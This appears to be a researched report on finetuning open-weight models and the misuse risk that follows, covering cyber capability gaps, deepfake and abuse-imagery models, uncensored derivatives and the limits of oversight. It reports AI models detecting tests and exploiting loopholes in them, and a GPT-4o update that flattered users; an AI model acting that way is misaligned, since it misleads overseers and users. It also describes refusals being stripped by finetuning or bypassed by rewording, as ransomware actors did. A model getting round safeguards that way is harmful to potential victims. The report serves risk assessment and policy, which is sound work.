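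### What finetuning adds to a clever prompt

People can also get past refusals by rewording their requests, without changing the model's weights. Lermen and colleagues tested how much finetuning adds to this by trying a simple prompting trick on the original Llama 2 chat models. Those models still refused between 35% and 55% of the harmful requests, while the finetuned 7B and 70B models refused none. More elaborate prompts would narrow that gap.

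Meta published the weights of the raw pretrained Llama 2 alongside the chat version, and in the tests above, the 7B raw model already gave harmful answers to most requests. A determined person could therefore get many of the same answers without finetuning. Finetuning would mainly make this more reliable and convenient, because the finetuned model follows instructions as well as the official chat version and needs no special wording. This matters most for long automated tasks, where one refusal halfway through can stop the work.

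A change to the weights also lasts, and other people can use it. One skilled person can train an adapter and post it online for others to load, which Lermen and colleagues compare to installing a plugin. Prompting tricks spread too, but the developer of a closed model can block them once they are known. The argument about prompts also doesn't apply to accidental damage. A business that builds on someone else's derivative may not know that the model's refusals are weaker, and its customers could get harmful answers without trying any tricks.

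Where the weights are kept affects whether a company can shut down a harmful finetuned model. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, stresses that finetuning weakened closed models as well as open ones, and argues that restricting open weights would not fix the underlying weakness. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, reply in effect that a company can detect and revoke a harmful derivative on its own servers, while nobody can do that for downloaded weights. Detection is less certain than they suggest, given that OpenAI's checks missed the 2023 runs. But a company that finds out late can still shut the derivative down if the weights have never left its servers. Hosted finetuning of an open-weight model does not guarantee this control, since Tinker's customers can download what they train.

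## Does finetuning give people dangerous abilities they would otherwise lack?

Finetuning can add dangerous abilities to a model. In 2026 Z.ai used it to make its open-weight model GLM-5.3 much better at attacking software, but that took the resources of a large developer. The small runs that most people can afford have mainly unlocked abilities the base model already had. In biology, a randomised trial found that AI help in the laboratory did not clearly benefit beginners. The danger so far has depended more on which base models companies release than on the price of finetuning them.

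### The argument that cheaper finetuning means more attacks

Chan and colleagues made the case for worry in 2023, using the example of small, non-state groups that want to carry out a chemical attack. They treat each group as weighing benefits against costs. If B is what the group expects to gain, by its own standards, and C is what the attack would cost it, including the risk of capture, the group attacks when B − C is above zero. For most groups it is below zero. The argument then has four steps:

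1. Cheaper finetuning leaves B unchanged, because the benefits depend on motives the group already has.
2. It lowers C, because a finetuned model can coach the group through parts of the work.
3. It also raises C somewhat, because states and other defenders can use finetuned models to prevent attacks or catch the attackers.
4. The fall in C is larger than the rise, so B − C increases across the whole population and some groups cross zero.

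Chan and colleagues conclude that more groups will attack, though not that every group will. They illustrate this with two overlapping curves and no numbers, so their argument gives the direction of the change but not its size. If hardly any groups are close to finding an attack worthwhile, even a large fall in costs would produce few extra attacks.

More attacks would not necessarily mean more harm. Chan and colleagues define risk as hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability, but analyse only hazard, the sources of harm. They accept that better defences could reduce the total damage even as attacks increase.

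### Motives and costs

The assumption of fixed motives fits ideological groups better than criminals, who attack for money. How much criminals can steal depends on how many victims have left their systems unprotected, so if defenders use the same models to fix those systems, B falls too.

The second step requires that computing costs were holding attackers back, which is doubtful for most serious groups. A group that could equip a chemical laboratory could also have paid the thousand dollars or so that finetuning a 65B model might have cost before QLoRA. QLoRA helped such a group less by lowering the cost than by removing the need to make two servers work together and to deal with a rental company that knows who its customers are.

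Chan and colleagues recognise that lack of expertise is the main obstacle for some groups. They expected programming to be a small part of that obstacle, because tutorials and free software were already plentiful, but they were much less sure about training data. Removing a model's refusals takes little data, all of it easy to find, but teaching the model something its developer deliberately left out may take examples that an outsider cannot get.

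They also argue that a model need not be brilliant to be useful to an attacker. Some attacks by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed because of small omissions, and a model might fill such gaps. Even a model that knows no more than a human expert could help, because looking for a willing expert may attract police attention.

However, they raise the problem of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down. A model trained on text may have learned little of it. They also cite an argument that testing whether an agent can spread is the hardest part of a biological attack, and seems to be far harder than making the agent. They conclude that public data might be enough to finetune a helpful model, but that it is still very uncertain whether finetuning can add new abilities.

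A later experiment by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, bears on the coaching claim. They had 153 beginners attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory, randomly assigning some to use AI models from mid-2025 and the rest to use the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

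This result supports the doubt about tacit knowledge, but it does not rule out useful help from AI. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated from the pooled results that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI help could have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The trial also tested beginners, and someone with laboratory training might get more from the same advice. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025.

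### Do defenders gain less?

Chan and colleagues focus on states to argue that finetuning helps defenders less than attackers. To deter attackers, a state has to identify and punish them. Identifying them is hard, they argue, mainly because states lack sensors in the right places, and a better model cannot analyse data that nobody collected. Where analysis is the problem, a state can already afford to build the models it needs. Punishment tends to fail because the attacker is in another country, which finetuning does not change.

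This argument is persuasive for chemical and biological attacks. It is less persuasive for cyberattacks, because the main defenders are the people who write and run software, and they can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. Chan and colleagues mention automated searches for software flaws as a possible exception, which has since become an important one.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis by Anthropic staff (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that the company gave the model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Open-weight models have helped defenders too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports Z.ai's claim that its GLM models have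 found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after safeguards stopped leading American models from helping.

After defenders find a flaw, however, someone has to write a fix, and every organisation that runs the software has to install it. An attacker needs only one organisation that hasn't installed it. So the fourth step of the argument remains plausible for cyberattacks, but it depends on how quickly defenders act and whether they get the capable models first.

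### Would these abilities become cheap anyway?

An obvious objection is that stopping people from finetuning open models would achieve little, because the cost of building a capable model from scratch keeps falling. Chan and colleagues answer it with a calculation. They assume that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, as the press had reported, and that the cost of a given level of ability halves every nine months. The number of months, t, until it costs $1,000 is then given by:

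100,000,000 × 0.5^(t/9) = 1,000

The cost has to fall by a factor of 100,000, or about 16.6 halvings. At nine months per halving, that would take about 12 years. Chan and colleagues argue that governments could use those years to develop defences, such as antiviral drugs that work against many viruses.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The nine-month figure comes from research on image recognition, not language models, and it counts only better algorithms, not cheaper hardware. If the cost halved every six months instead, the wait would be a little over eight years. The $1,000 target matters even more, because a group with $1 million to spend would need the cost to fall only 100-fold, which takes about five years at the original rate.

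Small groups have not had to pretrain strong models themselves, because companies have done so and published the weights. One such model, GLM-5.2, appeared in June 2026 with overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a closed model only six months older, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the US government. The calculation does show that small groups could not soon pretrain such models, since even five years is a long time in this field, but the twelve years would apply only if nobody released such weights.

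A later column on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, makes a different version of the objection. It argues that governments should prepare for a time when everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, on a desktop computer. The columnist considers trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and thinks governments should concentrate on improving cybersecurity. Chan and colleagues also want better defences, so they disagree with the columnist about whether a delay is achievable. The strongest open models still need more than a desktop computer, but anyone with a modest budget can rent the data-centre cards these models require.

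### Marginal risk

Whether finetuning adds to the danger depends on what people could do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond that of existing technology, including closed models and web search. They set out six things that a proper assessment should cover:

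1. The threat, meaning who would misuse the model and how.
2. How much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. How well existing defences deal with it.
4. Evidence that open models make the harm more likely or more severe than those existing technologies do.
5. How easily defences could adapt to the added risk.
6. The uncertainties and assumptions behind the analysis.

When they applied this list to earlier studies, on subjects from phishing emails to biological weapons, they found that the research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk. For instance, a study might show that a model gives accurate answers about something dangerous without checking whether a search engine gives them too. Chan and colleagues describe a threat and discuss the defences, but they offer only reasoning for the fourth item, which requires measurement. The laboratory trial came closer to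 meeting the list's requirements because its comparison group could use the internet.

A finetuned model might add nothing compared with one baseline and a lot compared with another. The baseline could be the original model with a cleverly worded prompt, which can already get past many refusals, as the previous section described. It could also be the best open model already available, or the best closed model that an attacker could use.

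If developers test each new model by comparing it with existing open models, every release can pass by being only slightly more dangerous than the last, while the total risk keeps growing. In the summer of 2026, three leading open-weight models appeared in two months. GLM-5.2 came out in June, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Kimi K3 did better on cyber tasks. GLM-5.3 followed in August. A developer who compares each model only with the one before it will miss most of the change over a year.

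### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI ran the most direct test of what finetuning can add, described in its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, the company finetuned them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to find out how dangerous someone else could make them.

They used reinforcement learning in both fields. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player tries to break into a specially prepared system. They then gave the finetuned models the same tests as other open-weight and closed models.

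The finetuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model from earlier that year. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards, in both biology and cybersecurity. The researchers judged that gpt-oss might slightly increase what was possible in biology with open-weight models but did not substantially advance it. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

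A clear strength of this design is that it tests more than the version the developer plans to release, since people can change an open-weight model as soon as they have it. OpenAI's researchers were also better equipped to finetune gpt-oss than almost any attacker, so if they could not make it very dangerous in 2025, a small group using the same methods probably could not either.

The conclusion is limited. OpenAI was judging its own product, and the tests measured performance on tasks, not success in a real attack. The comparison may also become outdated, because the weights will stay in circulation while training methods improve, and work that required a leading laboratory in 2025 may not require one later. Customers of hosted services such as Tinker can already run reinforcement learning on the larger gpt-oss model. We can also infer little about stronger base models from a finding about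 gpt-oss, and the evidence on those models has changed the most since then.

### How far open models trail closed ones

If the best open models are far behind the best closed ones, defenders have time to prepare before everyone can use the same abilities. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published its first estimate of this gap for cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that leading open-weight models performed like closed models that were four to seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025.

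The institute used two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could manage to ones for experts with over ten years' experience, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. In the second kind, a model had to carry out a long attack on a simulated computer network from start to finish. One of these attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. The institute treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and because a model may stall through poor planning as well as through a lack of cyber skill. The networks also had no defenders.

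Several other organisations have made comparable estimates. In the table, the gap is the time between the appearance of the two models.

| Open-weight model | Tester and test | Closed model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI, separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
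| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, index of cyber tests | best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic, building attacks | Claude Mythos Preview | 4–5 months |

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is the source of the Epoch AI figure. The figure is for a newer model than UK AISI's estimate but is at the upper end of the same range, so there is no clear sign that the gap kept shrinking over the summer. The tests differ too much for a difference of a month or two to be meaningful. All the estimates are for cyberattacks, and UK AISI warns against applying its estimate to other fields.

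These testers mostly used the models as their developers had released them. UK AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance and thinks its results slightly understate what they can do. A well-chosen finetuning run might therefore close part of the gap, but none of the testers measured how much.

The open models were also cheaper to use. At list prices, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Lower prices let an attacker afford more attempts, so the model does not need to succeed every time.

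### What further training added to GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai made purely by finetuning GLM-5.2, is the clearest case of finetuning adding a dangerous ability. Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding flaws. Z.ai then judged the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises results from two of Anthropic's tests. In the first, a model must turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a complete attack. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The second consists of 100 tasks that involve taking control of other programs. GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.2 had scored zero, and Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold.

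The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be chance, and so is the rise from zero to 4% when taken alone. Other evidence makes a real improvement much more likely. Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In a 17 September assessment that Fasano and colleagues quote, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. That agreement matters because Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's.

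The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 realistic attack scenarios in simulated networks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source software. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. Comparing code with a remembered original can reveal a planted flaw but not one that was already in the original, so such test scores may overstate the model's ability to find real flaws.

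Memory cannot explain everything, though. An Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, and spent less than an hour of their own time on it. According to Vonk, the model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack.

### Freed abilities and added abilities

After Z.ai published the weights, anyone who downloaded them had access to the new ability and hardly needed finetuning to use it. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios. Using simple techniques, Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques all failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Vonk estimates that removing the refusals altogether costs about $1,200. Better refusals would not have lasted long, for the reasons given in the previous section.

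For users of GLM-5.3, cheap finetuning adds little besides convenience. The release itself had a larger effect. When Mythos Preview was the only model with this level of skill, attackers could not buy access to it. By the autumn, closed models with similar or better skills were on general sale, but with safeguards and a company watching for misuse. The marginal risk of GLM-5.3 depends more on that difference in access than on its test scores. Over a month after its weights became public, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

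It can be hard to tell whether training has unlocked an ability the model already had or added a new one. A model that does well after a little training may have had most of the skill beforehand, like the one that improved at school maths when researchers trained just 13 numbers. The amount of training required is a reasonable guide. Ten examples can remove a model's refusals, but they are too few to teach it chemistry. Z.ai's training of GLM-5.3 needed the huge supply of simulated workspaces described earlier, which suggests that most of what the model gained was new.

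A small group would struggle to repeat that on its own. Computing is no longer the main obstacle at Tinker's prices, although the company can suspend customers it catches misusing the service. The group would also need many suitable tasks and the skill to train on them without damaging the model. Cybersecurity is relatively well suited to this kind of training because a program can check whether an attack on a practice system worked, which lets the model learn from thousands of attempts.

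Biology and chemistry offer no such shortcut, because checking whether a laboratory procedure works means carrying it out, which is slow and expensive and requires the skills the group lacks. Written questions can replace some of this testing, as they did in OpenAI's study, but a model trained on them learns to answer questions, and the laboratory trial suggests that good answers do not get most beginners through the practical work. The data problem that Chan and colleagues identified in 2023 is therefore still a barrier in the fields they worried about most. It is a much weaker barrier in cybersecurity, where the strongest developers are adding the abilities themselves.

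## What misuse of finetuned models has been observed?

The strongest evidence of misuse concerns images. Analysts confirmed thousands of AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, and researchers have found almost 35,000 downloadable models adapted to imitate real people, nearly all of them women. For language models, the evidence mostly shows what is available rather than how it is used. Thousands of modified versions without safeguards are free to download, and criminals sell others, but a well-documented series of ransomware attacks in 2026 relied on ordinary hosted models.

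### Child sexual abuse imagery

Image models turn a written description into a picture or, more recently, a video. Like language models, they are neural networks, and people adapt them with the same low-cost methods, especially LoRA. Many are much smaller than the leading language models, so a consumer graphics card has enough memory to finetune them.

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that works to find and remove child sexual abuse material online. Its 2026 summary, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, reports that in 2025 its analysts judged 8,029 AI-generated images and videos to show realistic abuse. They put 65% of the videos in Category A, the most extreme classification. The material appeared on mainstream commercial sites as well as the dark web.

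An analyst assessed each item, so these are confirmed cases, but the count covers all AI-made material, whether or not it came from a finetuned model. The evidence about finetuning is less direct. The foundation warns that people can finetune models on photographs of real abuse, which victimises the children in them again. Its March 2026 article, *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, quotes an offender on a dark-web forum who was surprised at how few limits one model had and looked forward to finetuned versions.

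*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) states that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Its sources include the foundation's research from 2024, so this ranking may not hold for the newer video models.

AI-generated abuse videos have increased fastest. The foundation's analysts recorded 13 such videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, according to its page *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The foundation notes that many more open video models became available in 2025, and cautions that the total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports.

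The overall figures support that caution. Desmarais (2026), in *‘Infinite violations’*, reports that AI-generated abuse imagery rose by 14% in 2025, which implies about 7,000 items in 2024. If the figures all count the same kind of material, the number of still images fell from about 7,000 to 4,600 while videos multiplied. Offenders may have switched to video, or analysts may have spent more time on it. Analysts also find it increasingly hard to tell whether an image is AI-made, so the count may miss some synthetic images.

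### Deepfakes of real people

The link to finetuning is clearest for deepfakes, which are fake images of identifiable people made without their consent. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) examined the public descriptions of thousands of models on Hugging Face and another popular site. They identified almost 35,000 variants for making deepfakes, 96% of which targeted women. Many of the variants were LoRA adapters.

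People had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since late 2022, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025). That is an average of about 430 downloads per variant. The number of users and the number of images made can't be determined from the download count, since one person can download many variants and one variant can generate thousands of images.

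Even so, this count is better evidence of misuse than a count of general-purpose models would be, because someone had to choose a real person and train a model to reproduce that person's likeness. Some variants may have produced only unwanted portraits, but the researchers concluded that the tools were intended to make sexualised images of women without their consent.

More recent reports suggest the problem has continued. In June 2026 the news site Transformer reported that Hugging Face hosted tools for making fake nude images of senior American politicians, including a former member of Donald Trump's cabinet. A month later, *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reported that researchers had found most of the site's models would generate deepfakes. This presumably refers to the image models they tested, since many models on the site produce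 only text.

### Language models without safeguards

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in Transformer's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Some uploaders openly market their derivatives for cyberattacks. One says that a derivative of GLM-5.3 still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, and the makers of another model claim that it has produced working malicious software in tests. Both claims are advertising by people who want others to download their models.

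Not all of the 6,500 models were finetuned. At least one of the tags refers to a different method, which edits the weights directly without training on examples. The published total does not show how many models people modified with each method. Casper and colleagues write that people have finetuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, but they do not separate the methods precisely either. Many of these derivatives could exist even if finetuning had stayed expensive.

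The number of models is also a poor guide to the number of people harmed. Uploaders choose the tags themselves, and one modified model can appear several times in different sizes or formats. Some models may have hardly any users, while a single popular derivative could serve thousands of criminals.

Many users have lawful reasons to want a model that does not refuse. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese article about the Transformer investigation. The developer has an interest in saying so and gives no figures. But Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey who criticizes the free distribution of models without safeguards, agrees that they help security professionals investigate flaws.

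Catherine Flick, a professor who works on ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks, because the developer loses control of the model once it is released. Stokel-Walker adds that a ready-made download reaches people who could not or would not remove the safeguards themselves.

### Criminal chatbots

For several years, security companies have watched criminals advertise chatbots without safeguards, but only one of the available studies estimates how many are finetuned. In *Dark AI*, the Russian security company BI.ZONE reports that uncensored language models accounted for 22% of the posts it studied. About 70% of these models were open models finetuned to produce malicious content. The other 30% were public models with prewritten prompts for getting past their restrictions. Prices ranged from nothing to $990 a month.

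BI.ZONE also tested the most popular of these models, and none could produce a ready-to-use tool. The best programs had a sound structure, but essential parts were broken or worked only partially. BI.ZONE concluded that such models could save an experienced criminal some time but could not make up for a lack of technical skill. That may change with derivatives of GLM-5.3, which is a much stronger base than most open models of earlier years.

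Other companies describe a market that depends less on finetuning. Rapid7 (2026) found that sellers of criminal AI services typically used finetuned open models, prompts that get past safeguards, or a new interface on top of a commercial service. Most of the services did not appear to run on models built from scratch. In February 2026 Google reported that one service sold as an independent model actually relied on commercial models, whose safeguards the sellers had bypassed with prompts. A seller can charge more for a custom model than for a prompt, so BI.ZONE's 70% may be too high if it was based on sellers' claims.

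It is also unclear how many criminals finetune models themselves. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026), which covers January and February, describes criminals' use of models on their own computers as growing but still limited. These models performed worse than commercial ones, and finetuning was mostly something people on criminal forums hoped to do. By contrast, Flashpoint (2026), another security company, reports that AI tools trained for cybercrime were already widely available to run locally in the first half of the year.

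The two accounts could both be true if a few skilled people finetune models and many others use them. The market may also have changed between the winter and the summer. But both companies sell protection against these threats, and neither gives figures that would resolve the question. Advertisements are also weak evidence. Sophos' *AI in the underground* lists criminal AI tools but notes that its researchers had not checked whether the tools could do what the sellers claimed.

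### Attacks that people have traced to AI

In a case from October 2026, researchers at the security company SOCRadar found an exposed server belonging to people who worked with two ransomware groups, which lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports that they targeted an estimated 62 organisations. The server held 8,257 messages from 133 sessions with AI agents, which carried out the break-ins while a person approved each step.

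The attackers used commercial models hosted by an outside company. When a model refused, they reworded the request instead of switching models. The available account mentions no finetuned model, although derivatives without safeguards were free to download. The attackers may have found the hosted models more capable or more convenient, and rewording evidently worked well enough for them to continue.

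Laboratories' threat reports also cover prompts and software more than finetuning. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) describes attackers moving beyond basic prompts to systems in which several AI agents work together. Such systems can work with or without a finetuned model.

However, these reports would cover hosted models more often than self-run ones even if criminals used both equally. A company can search its own records for customers who misuse its service, but it has no records of a model running on a criminal's own GPU. This partly explains why the reports contain little evidence about finetuned models.

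This also helps explain why misuse is much better documented for images. An abuse image is itself illegal and is the evidence, so an analyst can count it without knowing who made it or on which computer. A fraudulent email or malicious program usually carries no reliable sign of the model that helped write it.

### What does a lack of recorded attacks show?

GLM-5.3 has become the main test case for this question. On 29 September 2026, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic warned that the model's weak safeguards significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. A week later, Nathan Lambert replied in *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, noting that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. He saw "little public evidence that much has changed" more than a month after the weights' release.

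Lambert went further and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but no sudden change in the level of risk. He also thought that predictions of crippled infrastructure were falsifiable, and that the evidence so far was against them.

A run of serious software flaws and reported break-ins followed, which some people called "Black October". Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reported that experts linked the rise in attacks to the new models. Lambert reconsidered his earlier argument on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He largely stood by it but admitted to being nervous about it, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for the expensive repairs ahead. He also pointed out that finding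 a flaw is only one of several steps before anyone comes to harm.

The October flaws are weak evidence about finetuned open models. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model, to find the most prominent one, which was in PHP, the software behind a large share of websites.

The main reply to Lambert's original point is that attribution is hard and slow. Investigators can often reconstruct what an attacker did, but not which model gave the advice. Check Point Research describes sophisticated malware that experts first took for the work of a coordinated team. The experts learned that AI had helped to write it only because its developer made a security mistake. The ransomware case came to light through an exposed server. Without such mistakes, an attack planned with a private copy of a model may never be publicly identified as an AI attack.

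A simple calculation shows how much the silence can tell us. Suppose that each serious attack made with GLM-5.3 has a 10% chance of public attribution within the first weeks, independently of the others. The chance that n attacks all go unattributed is then:

0.9ⁿ

If each serious attack independently had a 10% chance of being publicly attributed within a month, the chance of seeing no public case that month would be 59% with five attacks and about 4% with 30. A month without an attribution would therefore be decent evidence that there weren't dozens of serious attacks, but hardly any evidence that there weren't a handful. Nobody has measured the real chance of attribution, and if it is below 10%, the lack of a public case would be even weaker evidence.

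Attribution matters less for the worst predictions, because everyone would have noticed if attackers had shut down power or payment systems across a country, even if no one could identify the model. Lambert's evidence is therefore stronger against predictions of sudden, widespread disruption than against predictions of a gradual rise in ordinary cybercrime. Even then, it covers only the first weeks after release, and attackers may need longer to learn to use a new model well.

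The dispute also has limited relevance to finetuning, since attackers hardly need to modify GLM-5.3. Even if investigators traced an attack to GLM-5.3, they would still have to establish whether the attacker had used the original model or a modified version.

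## Who can still oversee a model that anyone can finetune?

Developers can test a base model before releasing it, and companies that run or finetune models on their own servers can refuse customers. But once someone downloads the weights and finetunes them on their own GPU, nobody else can check the result. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have put most duties on the developers of large base models, and the computation used in a single-GPU finetuning run is millions of times below the main thresholds in their laws.

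### Testing before release

A developer's pre-release tests apply to one set of weights, and every finetuning run produces a different set. Ten examples can be enough to remove most of a model's refusals, so a good result for the base model is weak evidence about its derivatives.

A developer can partly allow for this by finetuning its own model as an attacker might and testing the result, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. When Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for the most-downloaded 2025 model from each of ten leading open-weight developers, only OpenAI's described such a test. The other nine developers may have run tests without publishing them, but people who build on their models cannot know whether they did.

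Even a developer willing to test a model against tampering can try only some of the possible changes. The outcome of an attack depends on the training data, the learning rate and the number of steps. People can also alter a model by deleting some of its weights or merging it with another model. Casper and colleagues found no testing framework that covered all these methods, and no general understanding of which attacks a tester could safely skip.

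Testing the base model has also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models more often detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

That leaves the person who makes the derivative. They can check whether it still refuses harmful requests by giving it a few hundred, which takes little time on the GPU used to train it. But a small business may only think to test whether its model does the job. Researchers studying emergent misalignment also found that a derivative can pass a standard test and still misbehave when a request resembles its training data.

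### Monitoring, bans and recall

Monitoring and account bans work only if requests go to a company's servers. On a private GPU, neither the training examples nor the model's answers have to pass through anyone else's computer.

A company can recall a model only if the model stays on its servers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

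If a developer finds a flaw in an open-weight model, it can publish a corrected version, but models finetuned from the old version keep the flaw. Their makers would have to repeat the finetuning on the new weights, and some will have lost interest or no longer have the training data. Harmful derivatives are also hard to withdraw because an adapter can be a file of a few dozen megabytes, which people can easily share privately.

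### Hosting sites, cloud companies and hosted finetuning

Derivatives are easier to oversee when people share them. The deepfake models in the previous section averaged about 430 downloads each, so removing one can affect many potential users. Taking a model off a large hosting site makes it harder to find, though existing copies remain.

Casper and colleagues say that sites like Hugging Face struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules, partly because of the number of models, the variety of designs and the constant flow of new uploads. Some violations can be detected without advanced techniques. Researchers found the deepfake models by reading their public descriptions, and a moderator could have done the same. But an uploader who wants to avoid attention can write a bland description, and then the site has to run the model to find out what it does. If the upload is an adapter,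 the site has to load the right base model first.

The EU's AI Act gives hosting sites little extra reason to do this work. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), when a developer uploads a model to another company's site, the developer rather than the site is the model's "provider", the party with the legal duties. The guidelines cover only the AI Act, so other laws may still require a site to remove illegal material.

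Cloud companies know who pays for their GPUs, but a small finetuning job does not stand out. Removing the refusals of a 70B model took 45 minutes on one GPU in 2024, and many customers rent one GPU for an hour for ordinary reasons. To tell the difference, a cloud company would have to inspect its customers' data and programs, which many businesses would not allow. Proposals to make cloud companies check their customers have therefore focused on very large orders. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required such checks for customers who rented enough computing power to train one of the largest models. It covered only clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly 300,000 times the top speed of an A100 GPU.

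Providers of hosted finetuning are in a much better position to oversee models because they can both screen the training examples and test the finished model before the customer uses it. Screening alone is not enough, since OpenAI's checks missed harmful runs in 2023, and Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised harmful data as an unsolved problem. Testing the finished model would catch some of what screening misses.

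This kind of oversight has become more useful now that most people need a hosted service to finetune the leading open models. But it ends when a customer downloads the trained weights, which Tinker allows.

### More people sharing the cost, more models to test

Besides their argument about attacks, Chan and colleagues made one in 2023 about the number of models that would need testing. It starts from two ways people can share the cost of finetuning.

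In decentralised training, people connect their GPUs over the internet and train a single model together. The connections are slow, so researchers have looked for ways to send less data and to divide the work better. In one experiment that Chan and colleagues cite, training over a network 100 times slower than a data centre's took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long.

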